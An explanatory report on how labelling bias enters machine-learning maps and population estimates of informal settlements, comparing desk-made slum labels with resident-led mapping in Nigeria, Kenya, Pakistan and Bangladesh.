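# Resident-Made Training Data for Machine Learning in Informal Settlements, and Whether It Keeps Bias Out of Models

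## What ground truth is and how bias enters it

An informal settlement is a neighbourhood built largely outside official planning, often without secure tenure or basic services. More than 1.16 billion people live in informal settlements and slums, over 130 million more than in 2015, according to UN-Habitat's *SDG 11 Global Report 2026*. Official maps and censuses often cover these places poorly. Published population estimates for Kibera, a settlement in Nairobi, range from 170,000 to more than 1.5 million, according to *A cross-sectional survey on the effectiveness of public health campaigns*.

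Governments, aid agencies and researchers increasingly use machine learning to fill these gaps. Software finds buildings in satellite images, estimates how many people live in them, or grades how deprived an area is. It learns from examples that people have labelled by hand. In some projects, residents of the mapped settlements make or correct the labels, and the organisers argue that this keeps bias out of the model and gives residents a say over data about them.

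Researchers use "ground truth" to mean both the labels they train a model on and the labels they score it against. In practice, they treat both as correct whether or not they are.

### How a model learns from labelled tiles

Google's Open Buildings, a free dataset of building outlines in Africa, is a typical case. To make it, Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues (2021), in *Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery*, collected 99,902 satellite images, each showing about 300 by 300 metres of ground at 50 centimetres per pixel. Annotators outlined the buildings in every image, 1.67 million buildings in all. Software then turned the outlines into a grid with a 1 for each pixel inside a building and a 0 for each pixel outside.

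The model is a neural network that takes in a tile and gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, its confidence that the pixel belongs to a building. The loss is a formula that compares this confidence with the label. In the most common version, cross-entropy, a pixel with label 1 and confidence *p* adds −log *p* to the loss, and a pixel with label 0 adds −log(1 − *p*), so a mistake made with high confidence adds far more than one made with low confidence. Training changes the network's internal weights in small steps to lower the total loss. Afterwards the software keeps the pixels above a chosen confidence, joins those that touch, and turns each patch into a building footprint, the outline of the building from above. Google's model produced 516 million footprints.

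No step in this procedure checks the labels against the actual street. If an annotator leaves out a house, its pixels are labelled 0, and training penalises the model for detecting it.

To test the model, researchers run it on tiles kept out of training, in this case 1,920 tiles with 80,672 labelled buildings. A detection usually counts as correct if the area it shares with a labelled footprint is at least half the area the two cover together. Precision is the proportion of detections that are correct, and recall is the proportion of labelled buildings that the model finds. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1, calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

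The test labels usually come from the same annotators, images and instructions as the training labels, mainly because of cost. *Extending Data for Urban Health Decision-Making* (Thomson, Linard and colleagues, 2019) describes field observation as the gold standard for neighbourhood data but extremely laborious and expensive. Most teams therefore pay for one round of labelling and set part of it aside for testing, so the test labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels. Some of Google's low scores in rural Sierra Leone and Mozambique arose because annotators had overlooked buildings, so a model could be marked wrong for correctly detecting them.

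Test data from elsewhere can have the same weakness. In *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets*, Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues (2026) scored seven datasets against reference footprints in 135 places. Overture Maps, which combines volunteer and software-made footprints, scored highest of the three that outline individual buildings, with a median F1 of 0.786. The team cautions that Overture's agreement with some of the reference maps may partly reflect a common origin in OpenStreetMap, the free world map that anyone can edit. In *Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality*, Okyere, Lu and Brunn (2025) used OpenStreetMap as the reference for Google's and Microsoft's footprints in five cities. The footprints matched well in Berlin and Houston, but Accra and Caracas may be under-represented. Where volunteers have not mapped a neighbourhood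 either, this kind of comparison cannot detect the missing buildings.

### Where bias enters

Bias can enter through how the thing being labelled is defined, which places are chosen, the labeller's judgement, and how people use the output.

The definition of "slum" causes the most trouble. UN-Habitat's *Definition of Informal Settlements* (2025) treats "slum" as a pejorative term that focuses on deprivation, and "informal settlement" as a description of how people come to build and live outside formal planning. Official statistics still merge the two. They count a household as a slum household if it lacks any one of five things: improved water, improved sanitation, enough living space, durable housing or secure tenure. Deciding whether a whole area is a slum takes a further rule. *Because space matters* (Lilford, Kyobutungi and colleagues, 2019) collects several such rules, which disagree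 on how to classify a cluster of 40 poor households.

| Definition | What makes an area a slum | Does a cluster of 40 households qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| UN-Habitat | At least half of households have one or more of the five deprivations | Yes; there is no minimum size |
| India, 2011 census | At least 300 people, or about 60–70 households, in congested, poorly built and unhygienic housing | Usually not |
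| Bangladesh, 2014 slum census | Five or more households in a compact, haphazard and unhealthy settlement | Yes |
| Brazil, national statistics institute | More than 50 adjoining households, most without title, and either a missing service or unplanned layout | No |

The minimum size of a slum ranges from 3 households to 200 across countries, according to UN-Habitat, and Thomson and colleagues cite a comparison of 21 cities that found 21 definitions. A model trained on labels from one country therefore learns that country's definition as well as what its buildings look like. Lilford and colleagues point out that machine learning has no reference standard for a slum, because a definition needs supporting evidence and gathering that evidence already requires a definition. Measured accuracy therefore depends on which reference map is used. A review, *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019), describes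 a satellite-derived slum map of Accra that agreed 94.3% with a field-based map from UN-Habitat and the city authority, while the same satellite map agreed less well with two maps derived from the census.

Some deprivation is also invisible from above. In Kathmandu, Thomson and colleagues contrast Shantinagar, a recent cluster of small shacks on a riverbank, with Bajra Nagar, about 40 years old, where the buildings are permanent and orderly but residents lack secure tenure and basic services. Most image-based methods would not identify Bajra Nagar as a slum, and better tracing would not help, because the images don't show what its residents lack.

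"House" and "dwelling" look simpler but need rules too. Google's annotators were told to ignore small outbuildings such as grain stores, which is sensible in a rural compound but could be a mistake where a family rents a structure of the same size. Balogun and colleagues dropped every footprint under 20 square metres to remove tracing errors, so their test does not cover one-room homes smaller than that. Population estimates also depend on how a household is defined. *A protocol for a multi-site, spatially-referenced household survey in slum settings* defines it as people who live in the same housing unit or connected premises, whereas many surveys also require shared cooking arrangements. The same building can therefore count as one household under the first definition and four under the second.

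The choice of places determines which roofs a model is trained on. The earlier SpaceNet building dataset covered six cities: Atlanta, Khartoum, Las Vegas, Paris, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. Google's training tiles cover a much wider area but cluster in East and West Africa. For the test set, Sirko and colleagues picked 47 regions by hand, including informal settlements and refugee facilities, because a random sample of the continent would have consisted mostly of empty land. This was reasonable, but it means their headline score depends on which regions they chose.

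Bias also enters through annotators' judgement. The smallest buildings in Google's data are about 6 pixels by 6, or 3 metres across. Annotators had to tell round thatched roofs from trees by looking for paths, clearings and shadows. Where homes stood too close together for them to see the boundaries, they drew one shape around the group and labelled it "dense building", which the team converted to an ordinary building label before training. This is harmless for a map of built-up land but a serious problem for a count of homes, and it happens only in crowded places. Timing also matters because settlements change between images. When Balogun and colleagues matched one satellite product to the dates of the reference images, its F1 score rose by 0.060 on average and by as much as 0.351 in one city.

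Errors in a map can cause harm that its makers never see. Gevaert, Buunk and van den Homberg (2024), in *Auditing geospatial datasets for biases*, audited four building datasets in Tanzania and the Philippines because relief agencies without local data may use them to estimate damage and distribute aid. They measured equality of opportunity, meaning whether real buildings have the same chance of appearing in the data whatever group they belong to. It was lowest between urban and rural areas. In Tanzania, OpenStreetMap and Overture also did badly across levels of wealth and population density. The pattern differed by dataset and by country, so an audit in one place is weak evidence about another. Population grids carry a similar risk. Using a simulated population for urban Namibia, *How accurate are WorldPop-Global-Unconstrained gridded population data at the cell-level?* reports substantial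 and systematic undercounting in slums. Even an accurate map can do harm, because a boundary that directs a clinic to a settlement can also direct an eviction crew. Thomson and colleagues therefore suggest publishing grid cells coarse enough to hide exact locations.

### Random error and labelling bias

Not all label error produces unfair results. Random error affects homes regardless of their location or appearance, whereas labelling bias is error that tends in one direction or affects some places or people more than others.

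Suppose two settlements, one spacious and one dense, have 1,000 homes each. A person tracing roofs from satellite images misses 5% of the homes in the spacious settlement and 40% in the dense one. A model that copies those labels perfectly counts 950 homes in the first and 600 in the second, and it scores 100% when tested on labels from the same tracer. An agency that divides aid in proportion to the counts gives the dense settlement 39% instead of 50%. If the tracer had missed 22.5% in both, the model would have counted 775 homes in each and the shares would have been equal. The total is 1,550 in both cases, so checking it against a citywide figure would not reveal which had happened.

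In general, a settlement with *N* homes and miss rate *m* receives a share proportional to *N*(1 − *m*). When *m* is the same everywhere, the factor (1 − *m*) cancels, so the misses don't change the shares. But if the agency sends one kit per counted home, equal misses still leave each settlement 225 kits short.

The example assumes that the model reproduces the tracer's omissions. Whether a real network does so depends on what the missed homes have in common. Suppose the tracer skipped 40% of the homes in the dense settlement through inattention, so that missed and traced roofs look alike. A network trained with cross-entropy would then tend towards a confidence of about 0.6 for all of them, and with a cut-off of 0.5 it would detect every home. Now suppose the tracer skipped the small roofs that touch their neighbours. These omissions can be predicted from the image, so the network learns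 that small touching roofs are not buildings. The second case is more dangerous, and it is also more likely in a crowded settlement, because people miss roofs that are hard to see.

Experiments fit this reasoning. In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors*, Saif, Rahman and colleagues (2026) left out random pixel errors because networks tolerate them better than errors with a spatial pattern. They altered clean labels in four patterned ways (shifting them, coarsening them, loosening the outlines, deleting objects) and adjusted the changes so that each version agreed equally well with the original. Shifting labels by random offsets did the least harm on all nine datasets. They also trained on real flawed labels, such as an older, coarser land-cover map of the same area, and on four of five datasets these reduced accuracy more than a simulated error of similar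 size. They could measure these effects only because they kept clean labels for the final test.

Without clean labels, scoring can rank models in the wrong order. In the two-settlement example, a network that found all 2,000 homes would have 450 detections with no matching label and an F1 of 0.87, while the network that copied the omissions would score 1.0. Some training choices could also favour models that miss homes. Sirko and colleagues got better test results when they gave hard examples less weight. They suspected that some of these examples had wrong labels, and inspecting the tiles supported this. Where the hard examples are crowded neighbourhoods with correct labels, giving them less weight might lead the model to miss homes there.

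Comparing scores between groups may not reveal bias either. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) gives a small example in which a classifier appears fair only because its training labels are wrong. Label errors can also affect groups differently even when they are equally common in each. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023), a study of classifiers in general, the same level of label error changed the calibration error (the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right) 1.5 times as much for the minority group as for the majority. Settlements that supply only a few of the training tiles may be affected in the same way as the minority group.

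### The claim, and who counts as local

This report tests the claim that labels made by residents stop such errors at the source. *Population Mapping in Informal Settlements with High-Resolution Satellite Imagery and Equitable Ground-Truth* (Klemmer, Yeboah and colleagues, 2020) makes this claim for labels made with local partners and trained residents, and other projects use similar reasoning.

Resident-made data seems most likely to keep out bias that comes from errors of judgement. Someone standing in the lane can see where one home ends and the next begins, and a neighbour knows which doors lead to homes and which to a shop or a chapel. Residents can influence definitions only if the project lets them change the categories. They have less influence over sampling, since the organisers have usually picked the settlements before recruiting anyone there, and they may have no control over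 what an agency later does with the map.

Much also depends on who made the labels. "Local" may mean residents, students from the city, NGO staff or officials, and often a mixture. Satterthwaite, in *Alternative data sources for cities and communities*, describes how residents of Magada, a settlement of more than 35,000 people in Epworth, just outside Harare, made the maps and the household count with support from a federation of poor urban residents, an NGO and urban planning students. In Namibia, a federation of shack dwellers mapped every informal settlement in the country with help from an NGO and the national government. Volunteers who have never visited a settlement may help with the remote tracing that comes before fieldwork.

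These people know different things. A planning student from across the city can read a satellite image and recognise local building styles, but may not know that one long roof covers six rented rooms. An official knows the legal category of the land. A resident knows who lives behind which door, at least in the part of the settlement they use, and a tenant and a landlord may know different parts. Satterthwaite reports that federations overcome residents' hostility towards outside data gatherers, which suggests that this hostility can cause even a skilled outsider's survey to miss homes.

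Local mappers also want different things from the map. A resident who expects the count to bring water points has a reason to include every structure, and one who fears demolition has a reason to leave some out. An official may want the settlement to look smaller, or larger if a grant depends on its size. Replacing a remote tracer with a local mapper therefore removes one likely cause of labelling bias but may introduce another. Any new bias depends on whether the mapper lives in the settlement, studies there or governs it.

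## Lahore, Karachi and Mumbai: labels made without residents

Resident-made labels are worth collecting only if they improve on what specialists can produce at a desk. *SLUM-i* (Mukhtar, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison. Its data consist of 14,458 satellite image tiles from seven cities, each with a mask that marks which pixels lie inside an informal settlement. The datasets for Lahore, Karachi and Mumbai were made for the paper, and those for the other four cities came from earlier work.

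For Lahore, the team obtained the official registry from the Katchi Abadis Directorate, the office for informal settlements (*katchi abadis*). Two annotators, working separately, used the registry and Google Earth images to draw 266 settlement polygons. A joint review then settled their disagreements using municipal records. The team does not report how often the annotators disagreed, and the procedure includes no step for residents to check the outlines.

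For Karachi and Mumbai, the team relied on satellite images and public maps. The Mumbai map, from the city's Slum Rehabilitation Authority, dates from 2015, and the Karachi map from 2023. Software cut Esri's World Imagery, an online satellite basemap, into tiles about 260 to 290 metres wide and converted the maps' settlement outlines into pixel labels. The basemap combines images from different dates, so an outline and the image under it may be years apart. If the authorities cleared a Mumbai settlement after 2015, its land could still be labelled as slum.

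### What desk-made labels do well

With a registry, two people could label settlements across a whole city without visiting them. Lahore's tiles cover about 115 square kilometres. In *The Scope of Earth-Observation to Improve the Consistency of the SDG Slum*, Kuffer, Wang and colleagues (2018) estimated that the sharpest satellite images cost around $25 per square kilometre, or about $2,900 for that area. Mukhtar and colleagues used a basemap instead of these images.

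Specialists can also apply one rule across many cities. Kohli, Kerle and Stein drew on 50 experts covering 16 countries to build a general description of slums for image analysis. Breuer, Friesen and colleagues (2024), in *The unseen population*, used a single physical description (dense, small, low buildings in a complex arrangement) to identify slums in eight cities on three continents. Zhu and co-authors produced slum probability maps for 55 cities.

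Residents' data is harder to compare between places. Slum Dwellers International, a network of federations of slum residents, runs the Know Your City campaign, in which residents map and count their own settlements, but only where a federation is active. Breuer and colleagues note that the counting process varies and that the totals tend to be round numbers.

This consistency is the best argument for expert labels. Equal miss rates don't change each settlement's share of aid, so a single team could divide a budget more fairly than twenty groups of residents who work carefully but by different rules, even if the residents' total is more accurate. This holds only if the experts' errors are equally common in every kind of settlement.

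### What desk-made labels inherit

A settlement missing from the registry is likely to be missing from the labels too. Mukhtar and colleagues write that official datasets in Pakistan largely omit urban slums. They do not estimate how many settlements Lahore's registry omits, but Kuffer and colleagues give figures for Bangalore. The state slum board there recognised 597 slums, while a local association mapped more than 1,500. The official list included about 40% of the slums but two-thirds of their area (113 of 169 hectares), so the missing slums tended to be smaller.

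Money also affects which settlements are officially listed. In India, slums that the authorities have formally notified are entitled to basic upgrading, and some cities have stopped notifying new ones because they cannot pay for the work. Official sources can also contradict each other. For 2011, the census put the share of Ahmedabad's population living in slums at 4.5%, while the municipality put it at 18%. Breuer and colleagues cite a comparison of official maps of São Mateus, in São Paulo, which found that the maps matched for only about 59% of slums. Omissions like these are labelling bias because they affect small settlements and cities with little money for upgrading more than others.

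Omissions also change what a 0 in the mask ("background") means. Mukhtar and colleagues warn that it marks only land outside the available polygons, and that nobody has independently confirmed this land to be formal.

Even a complete registry would leave a second problem, deprivation that images don't show, as in Kathmandu's Bajra Nagar. According to Kuffer and colleagues, images can show density, roofing material and hazardous sites but give only indirect signs of water supply, sanitation and tenure. Mukhtar and colleagues compare Zia Colony, an informal settlement in Lahore, with Township, a planned development in the same city. Both appear as dense built-up land. Gram-Hansen, Azam and colleagues found in *Mapping Informal Settlements in Developing Countries using Machine Learning and Low Resolution* (2019) that formal and informal buildings in El Geneina, Sudan, had the same roofing material,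 so a classifier based on colour alone could not separate them. Annotators with a registry can still draw the legal boundary between two similar neighbourhoods, but the model then has to learn a distinction that may not be visible in the images.

The third difficulty is that SLUM-i's polygons mark areas without showing how many homes or shops they contain. Adding building outlines solves only part of the problem, because outlines don't show how many people live inside. WorldPop, a research group that makes population maps, offers a tool that estimates population from building footprints. Its default values for urban Kenya are 3.6 people per household, 1.1 households per building and 63% of buildings residential, or about 2.5 people per building. A single building with a row of ten rented rooms and three people in each would hold 30.

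### What the SLUM-i scores measure

Mukhtar and colleagues score their models by intersection over union, the same ratio of shared to combined area used to judge whether a building detection is correct. They average the scores for settlements and background, and a perfect match with the labels scores 1.

To manage with fewer labels, the team trained models with the labels for only 10%, 20% or 30% of the labelled training tiles and withheld the rest. In this semi-supervised method, the model predicts a label for each unlabelled pixel. If its confidence is high enough, the prediction is used as the correct label, and the model is trained to give the same answer for a distorted version of the tile. The usual confidence cut-off of 0.95 can reject too many settlement pixels, because models tend to be less confident about the rarer class, so the team lowered it for that class.

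They also dropped the 20% of unlabelled tiles that looked least like the labelled ones, to exclude scenes such as dense vegetation and highways. This filter could also remove a kind of settlement that the labelled tiles do not include.

The table gives scores for models built on DINOv2, an image network pretrained on general images. Each score is an average over five runs. The columns for 10% and for all labels give scores for models trained only on labelled tiles.

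| City | Tiles | Tiles with any settlement | 10% of labels | SLUM-i method, 30% of labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lahore | 1,687 | 34.3% | 0.518 | 0.534 | 0.552 |
| Karachi | 4,363 | 16.9% | 0.548 | 0.567 | 0.576 |
| Mumbai | 3,741 | 35.7% | 0.605 | 0.600 | 0.594 |
| El Daein, Sudan | 2,585 | 41.7% | 0.692 | 0.762 | 0.799 |
| El Geneina, Sudan | 1,936 | 37.6% | 0.661 | 0.721 | 0.747 |
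| North Nairobi | 111 | 47.7% | 0.687 | 0.726 | 0.715 |
| Medellín | 35 | 77.1% | 0.272 | 0.933 | 0.949 |

The method saves labels. In El Daein, it reached 0.762 with 30% of them, against 0.799 for ordinary training with all of them.

The scores for the three South Asian cities are weaker than they look. If settlements cover 10% of the land in the tiles, a map showing no settlements would score 0.9 for background and 0 for settlements, an average of 0.45. Lahore's 0.552 is not far above that. If its background score was 0.9, its settlement score was only about 0.2.

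More labels of the same kind helped little in Lahore and Mumbai. Using all the labels instead of 10% raised Lahore's score by 0.034 and lowered Mumbai's slightly, while El Daein's rose by 0.107. Formal and informal districts in the South Asian cities may look too similar for a model to tell apart. Missing settlements or outdated outlines in the labels would also lower scores, and the benchmark has no independent check on the ground to separate these explanations.

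Medellín has the highest score, 0.949, but its source marks the reference map as less than 75% complete, and the city has only 35 tiles. The score therefore shows close agreement with an incomplete map of a small area.

The test labels come from the same source as the training labels, as is usual. Mukhtar and colleagues also split the data by tile, so tiles from one settlement can end up in both the training and test sets, and a model may do well by recognising a neighbourhood it has already seen. The team plans to test on separate areas in future. Gram-Hansen and colleagues' tests within a single region have the same weakness, because they split the region's labelled points at random.

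Scoring a settlement map by pixel also measures accuracy over land, while most users of the map care about people. Kuffer and colleagues report that about 60% of Nairobi's deprived population lives on roughly 4% of the city's built-up area, while in Dar es Salaam about 70% lives on 60% of the built-up area. An error over one hectare could affect far more people in Nairobi than in Dar es Salaam.

### How far experts disagree

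The Lahore team's joint review produced one outline per settlement, but other specialists might have drawn different ones. Kohli, Stein and Sliuzas (2016) measured such differences in *Uncertainty analysis for image interpretations of urban slums*, using 19 expert interpretations of satellite images for each of three cities, Ahmedabad, Nairobi and Cape Town. The experts could disagree about whether an area was a slum or where it ended. The researchers modelled the outlines as random sets, treating each as one draw from many possible outlines, which gives every spot on the map a probability of lying inside the slum. They then resampled the outlines repeatedly to estimate how much the boundary varied.

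The experts' identification and delineation of slums differed significantly across the cities, but their experience of slum research made no significant difference. This suggests that hiring more experienced interpreters would not remove the disagreement. Breuer and colleagues report that Kuffer and colleagues also found substantial differences when they asked several experts to outline the same slums.

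These differences limit what any score can mean, especially for small settlements. Breuer and colleagues cite an average slum area of about one hectare, the area of a square 100 metres wide. If one expert draws that square and another places the boundary 10 metres further out on every side, the two outlines have an intersection over union of 0.69. A model that reproduced the second expert's outline perfectly would therefore score only 0.69 against the first expert's. For a square slum 500 metres wide, the same 10-metre difference would give a score of 0.92.

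A benchmark with a single outline per settlement hides disagreement between annotators. In *Coupling Uncertainties with Accuracy Assessment in Object-based Slum Detections*, a study of Jakarta, Pratomo, Kuffer and colleagues point out that most researchers test how accurately a model classifies slums but neglect the uncertainty in making the reference data. Publishing both Lahore annotators' original outlines would have shown where they disagreed, but not the errors both made because they were looking at the same image and registry.

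### Labellers who leaned towards "no building"

An earlier project shows how double labelling can leave such shared errors in place. *Mapping the world population one building at a time* (Tiecke, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes using Facebook's computing resources to detect buildings in 18 countries. Labellers marked whether each of 150,000 image patches, about 32 metres wide, contained a building. At least two people labelled every patch, and the team removed patches with conflicting labels. Against a set of trusted answers, a single labeller was right about 85% of the time.

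Removing the patches on which two labellers disagreed would have worked well if their errors had been independent. Two people who are each right 85% of the time would disagree on 25.5% of patches and both be wrong on 2.25%, so only about 3% of the remaining labels would be wrong. Tiecke and colleagues nevertheless found a large proportion of incorrect labels, especially in rural areas, where images were often poor. They explain that labellers tended to answer "no building" because most patches were empty. Two people with the same expectation will often make the same mistake, and the wrong label then stays in the data.

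The team concluded that their model, at over 90% accuracy, was better than a human at this task. But they measured the model against human-labelled test patches and the labellers against the trusted set, so the two accuracy figures are not directly comparable. Buildings also appeared in only 7% of the randomly chosen test patches, so a model that labelled every patch "no building" would have been 93% accurate. The precision (0.947) and recall (0.913) of the team's model are better evidence, since a model that found no buildings would have had a recall of 0.

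Tiecke and colleagues also checked their map without relying on images. They compared it with the locations of 11,957 households in a survey of Malawi and found a detected building within 100 metres of 98.3% of them. The missed households tended to live in smaller and more remote structures. This is good evidence that the model found villages, but weaker evidence of how well it detects homes in crowded settlements, where a missed home will usually have a detected one within 100 metres.

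A yes-or-no label also can't show how crowded a settlement is, because a patch with one large house and a patch with fifteen shacks both get a "yes". The team then spread each census area's population equally over its built-up cells. In metropolitan Accra, they had a single census area to divide among 7,279 counting areas. Their map assigned too few people to the smaller counting areas, which are probably denser, and too many to the larger ones. Across the urban counting areas they tested in Ghana, it explained only about 10% of the variation in population.

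### Undercounts in population grids

The Facebook project produced a gridded population dataset, a map that divides a country into small cells and estimates how many people live in each. Most such datasets use satellite data to distribute census totals for larger areas among the cells.

Breuer and colleagues describe an earlier test of nine population grids against residents' Know Your City counts for 118 settlements in Lagos, Port Harcourt and Nairobi. It found that WorldPop's grid systematically underestimated the slum population. The most accurate grid, from the Facebook project, estimated a typical settlement's population at 39% of the residents' count, and the least accurate estimated it at 9%. The researchers also checked a satellite-derived slum map of Lagos, made using training locations that local experts had ranked by income. It overlapped only 24 of the 32 settlements that residents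 had mapped there.

The residents' counts are a useful reference, but they are estimates. Residents count every front door, visit a sample of households to estimate the average size, multiply the two and discuss the result at a public meeting. The researchers discarded 16 of the original 134 settlements after checking the data, but some doubtful figures seem to remain. The highest density in the Nairobi counts is equivalent to 34,760 people in a square 200 metres wide, or almost nine people for every ten square metres of land. That is hard to believe, even with several storeys, and suggests an error in the count or in the boundary, which the researchers had redrawn from screenshots. But such errors would have to be very large and mostly in one direction to explain the whole gap.

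Breuer and colleagues tested WorldPop's grid more widely, against 80 published population figures for individual slums in their eight cities. The figures came from sources including surveys, academic studies and community counts. Most of the grid's estimates were too low. In Mumbai, Dhaka, Cairo and Caracas, the median estimate was only 4% to 13% of the published figure. In Cape Town, the median was 68% for the townships and 24% for the informal settlements. If the published figures are about equally reliable for both, the grid's error depends on the kind of settlement, and any budget divided according to the grid would give settlements the wrong shares.

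An earlier test in São Paulo found an error of only 6% for slums. Breuer and colleagues point out that the test's reference data were also an input to the grid, so the test could not detect errors in the census itself. They cite a literature review which found that censuses missed about 46% of slum populations on average.

Even with a perfect census, a population grid would undercount crowded places if the census areas were too large. Suppose a census area has 20,000 people in 100 built-up cells, and 10,000 of them live in ten of those cells. If the grid spreads everyone evenly, each cell gets 200 people, so the ten crowded cells get 2,000 in total, a fifth of the true number. The building labels in this example are all correct, so better labels alone would not fix the undercount.

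Population grids also undercount rural areas. *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen, 2025) compared five grids with the number of people resettled by 307 dam projects in 35 countries. The grids' counts were 53% to 84% too low. Together with the slum tests, this suggests that the grids perform badly in both very dense and very sparse areas.

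Counts from inside settlements can help correct population grids as well as test them. Thomson et al. (2021) used a simulated population for Namibia and found that measurements from building footprints and training data from slums greatly improved a grid's accuracy. *Making urban slum population visible* describes a pilot in Nairobi in which researchers and slum residents gathered data together, and the researchers combined it with satellite images. They found that how people were distributed within the slums was related to the physical layout, so a model could use the images to extend the residents' counts to uncounted areas.

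## Seven settlements in four countries: mapping with trained local people

The Improving Health in Slums project trained people in Nigeria, Kenya, Pakistan and Bangladesh to collect the on-the-ground data that population grids lack. Researchers at the University of Warwick ran it from 2017 to 2021 with partner institutions in the four countries. They planned a health care survey of about 1,000 households in each of seven settlements. Nobody had a list of households to sample from, so the team mapped every building and recorded who lived in it. Researchers later used the Nigerian maps to train a model that detects buildings.

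The settlements are Sasa and Idikan in Ibadan, Bariga in Lagos, Korogocho and Viwandani in Nairobi, Azam Basti in Karachi and Korail in Dhaka. The smallest covers a third of a square kilometre and the largest, Sasa, about one and a quarter. Because the team followed the same steps with the same software everywhere, its results can be compared between spacious and crowded settlements. According to the University of Warwick's *Geo-spatial Mapping of Health Services in Slums*, the plan was to store the maps on OpenStreetMap so that other organisations could use them, which also makes them available to anyone who wants a settlement cleared.

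### Permission, boundaries and recruits

To get access to the settlements in Nairobi, the team first sent its research plan and ethics approval to the county's health managers and obtained authorisation from the national science commission, according to *A protocol for a multi-site, spatially-referenced household survey in slum settings*. It then met the government chiefs based inside the settlements, who arranged meetings with committees of community leaders and representatives. At these meetings, committee members could raise concerns and the team secured access. In Nigeria, the team obtained permission from the state governments, visited the chairpersons of the local government areas and then met the traditional chiefs. Sasa has two chiefs, one for the Yoruba community and one for Hausa migrants.

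Community leaders also helped the team define each settlement's boundary, because official boundaries were often out of date or considered wrong. In Lahore, by contrast, two annotators drew the settlement outlines from a registry and satellite images.

The local partners also recruited resident mappers through community leaders, and invited interested residents to a first mapping event for training (Porto de Albuquerque, Yeboah and colleagues, 2019, *Towards a participatory methodology for community data generation*). This is a practical way to find people, but leaders probably put forward people they already know. *Analysis of OpenStreetMap Data Quality at Different Stages* (Yeboah, Porto de Albuquerque and colleagues, 2021) leaves the social profile of the mappers to future work, so it is unclear whether the mappers included tenants or recent arrivals.

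### Training and tracing

The Warwick team trained staff at the partner institutions over Skype, who then held mapping events, called mapathons, in their own cities. The training material explained how to open an OpenStreetMap account and draw points, lines and polygons over a satellite image. A separate manual covered data collection. The project trained 86 people in Kenya, 43 in Nigeria, 26 in Pakistan and 14 in Bangladesh, according to the slides *Analysis of OpenStreetMap data quality at different stages* (Yeboah, Troilo and colleagues, 2019). In Karachi, some residents opened their first email account at a mapathon.

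Volunteers traced the settlements in the Tasking Manager, a free website run by the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, a charity that organises volunteer mapping. The site divides a settlement into small squares. A volunteer picks a square, which locks it so nobody else can work on it, and then traces the roofs and roads visible in the image. The edits go directly into OpenStreetMap. The team bought recent, cloud-free images for this step, with each pixel covering about 50 centimetres of ground.

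Experienced mappers, some of them recruited by the project from Pakistan, Ghana and Bangladesh, then checked the squares in a more advanced editor, which makes faults such as overlapping buildings easier to find. They compared the tracing with the same satellite image the volunteers had used, so they could correct untidy drawing but were likely to misread the same roofs, as Lahore's two annotators may have done.

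Residents did not take part in every stage. Slides by Porto de Albuquerque, Yeboah and colleagues (2018), *Slum health mapping as catalyst for a collaborative agenda*, list community members among those who traced buildings and those who did fieldwork. For the online checks, they list only the partner institutions and OpenStreetMap volunteers.

### Checking every building on foot

Fieldworkers began by walking the roads and footpaths with handheld GPS receivers, and mappers added the recorded tracks to OpenStreetMap. This gave the fieldworkers a network of lanes to navigate by. GPS alone did not work for mapping individual homes.

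For the buildings, the team printed the digital map on paper, with a QR code on each sheet. Fieldworkers compared each building with its outline and drew corrections on the sheet for errors such as a misplaced wall or a missing structure. Staff scanned the sheets, laid the scans over the digital map and edited it to match.

Fieldworkers also filled in a short form on a tablet for each building. The form gave the building a unique 13-digit code and recorded its use, such as a home or a shop. Fieldworkers marked the code on the building in permanent ink so that later teams could find it. If two people disagreed about which building a record belonged to, they could use the paper map to settle it.

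In the last step, fieldworkers listed every household in each building that contained homes, under the name of its head or its family name. If neighbours had not seen a household for three months, the team no longer counted it as resident. This rule probably affected many entries, since earlier research that the team cites found that about 25–30% of the population of two Nairobi slums changed each year. The team mapped every household to the centre of its building.

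The household list shows that a count of buildings is a poor guide to the number of people. *Primary care doctor and nurse consultations among people who live in slums* (2022), which reports the resulting health survey, estimates each settlement's population from the project's data. Dividing these estimates by the final number of buildings gives 2.8 people per building in Sasa, 3.8 in Korogocho, 6.0 in Viwandani, 8.9 in both Bariga and Korail, and 13.1 in Azam Basti, where many buildings have several storeys. The figures for Korogocho and Viwandani, both in Nairobi, are well above WorldPop's default of about 2.5 for urban Kenya.

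These differences would matter to an agency dividing aid between Sasa and Bariga. Bariga has 31% of the two settlements' buildings but 58% of their people. If the agency divided aid by number of buildings, it would give Bariga about half its fair share, even with perfect building outlines. To avoid this, it would also need to know how many people lived in each building.

### How the team measured completeness

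Most studies judge OpenStreetMap by comparing it with an official map. These settlements had no reliable official map, so Yeboah and colleagues used the finished fieldwork map as the reference. OpenStreetMap records every edit and gives each building an identifier, so they could see what the map contained at any earlier date.

They defined building completeness at time *k* as

*C*(*k*) = *B*(*k*) ÷ *B*(end)

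where *B*(end) is the number of buildings on the map after fieldwork. *B*(*k*) is the number of buildings that were on the map at time *k*, were still there after fieldwork and had not changed in between. The growth in completeness during a stage is the score at its end minus the score at its start.

Suppose volunteers trace 90 buildings. Fieldworkers leave 50 unchanged, correct the outlines of 30, delete 10 that do not exist and add 20 that the volunteers missed. The final map has 100 buildings, so remote tracing scores 50%, even though the volunteers found 80 of the 100.

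### Results by settlement

The table lists the settlements in order of building density. Yeboah and colleagues identify them only by city, but the areas and descriptions match those of settlements named in the project's other papers.

| Settlement | Buildings per km² | Main mappers | Completeness added by remote tracing | Completeness added by fieldwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sasa, Ibadan | 1,706 | Postgraduate students | 66% | 16% |
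| Bariga, Lagos | 3,037 | Postgraduate students | 55% | 45% |
| Idikan, Ibadan | 4,705 | Postgraduate students | 59% | 41% |
| Azam Basti, Karachi | 6,415 | Local and remote mappers, including some residents | 0% | 100% |
| Viwandani, Nairobi | 12,450 | Trained residents | 64% | 36% |
| Korogocho, Nairobi | 12,888 | Trained residents | 32% | 68% |
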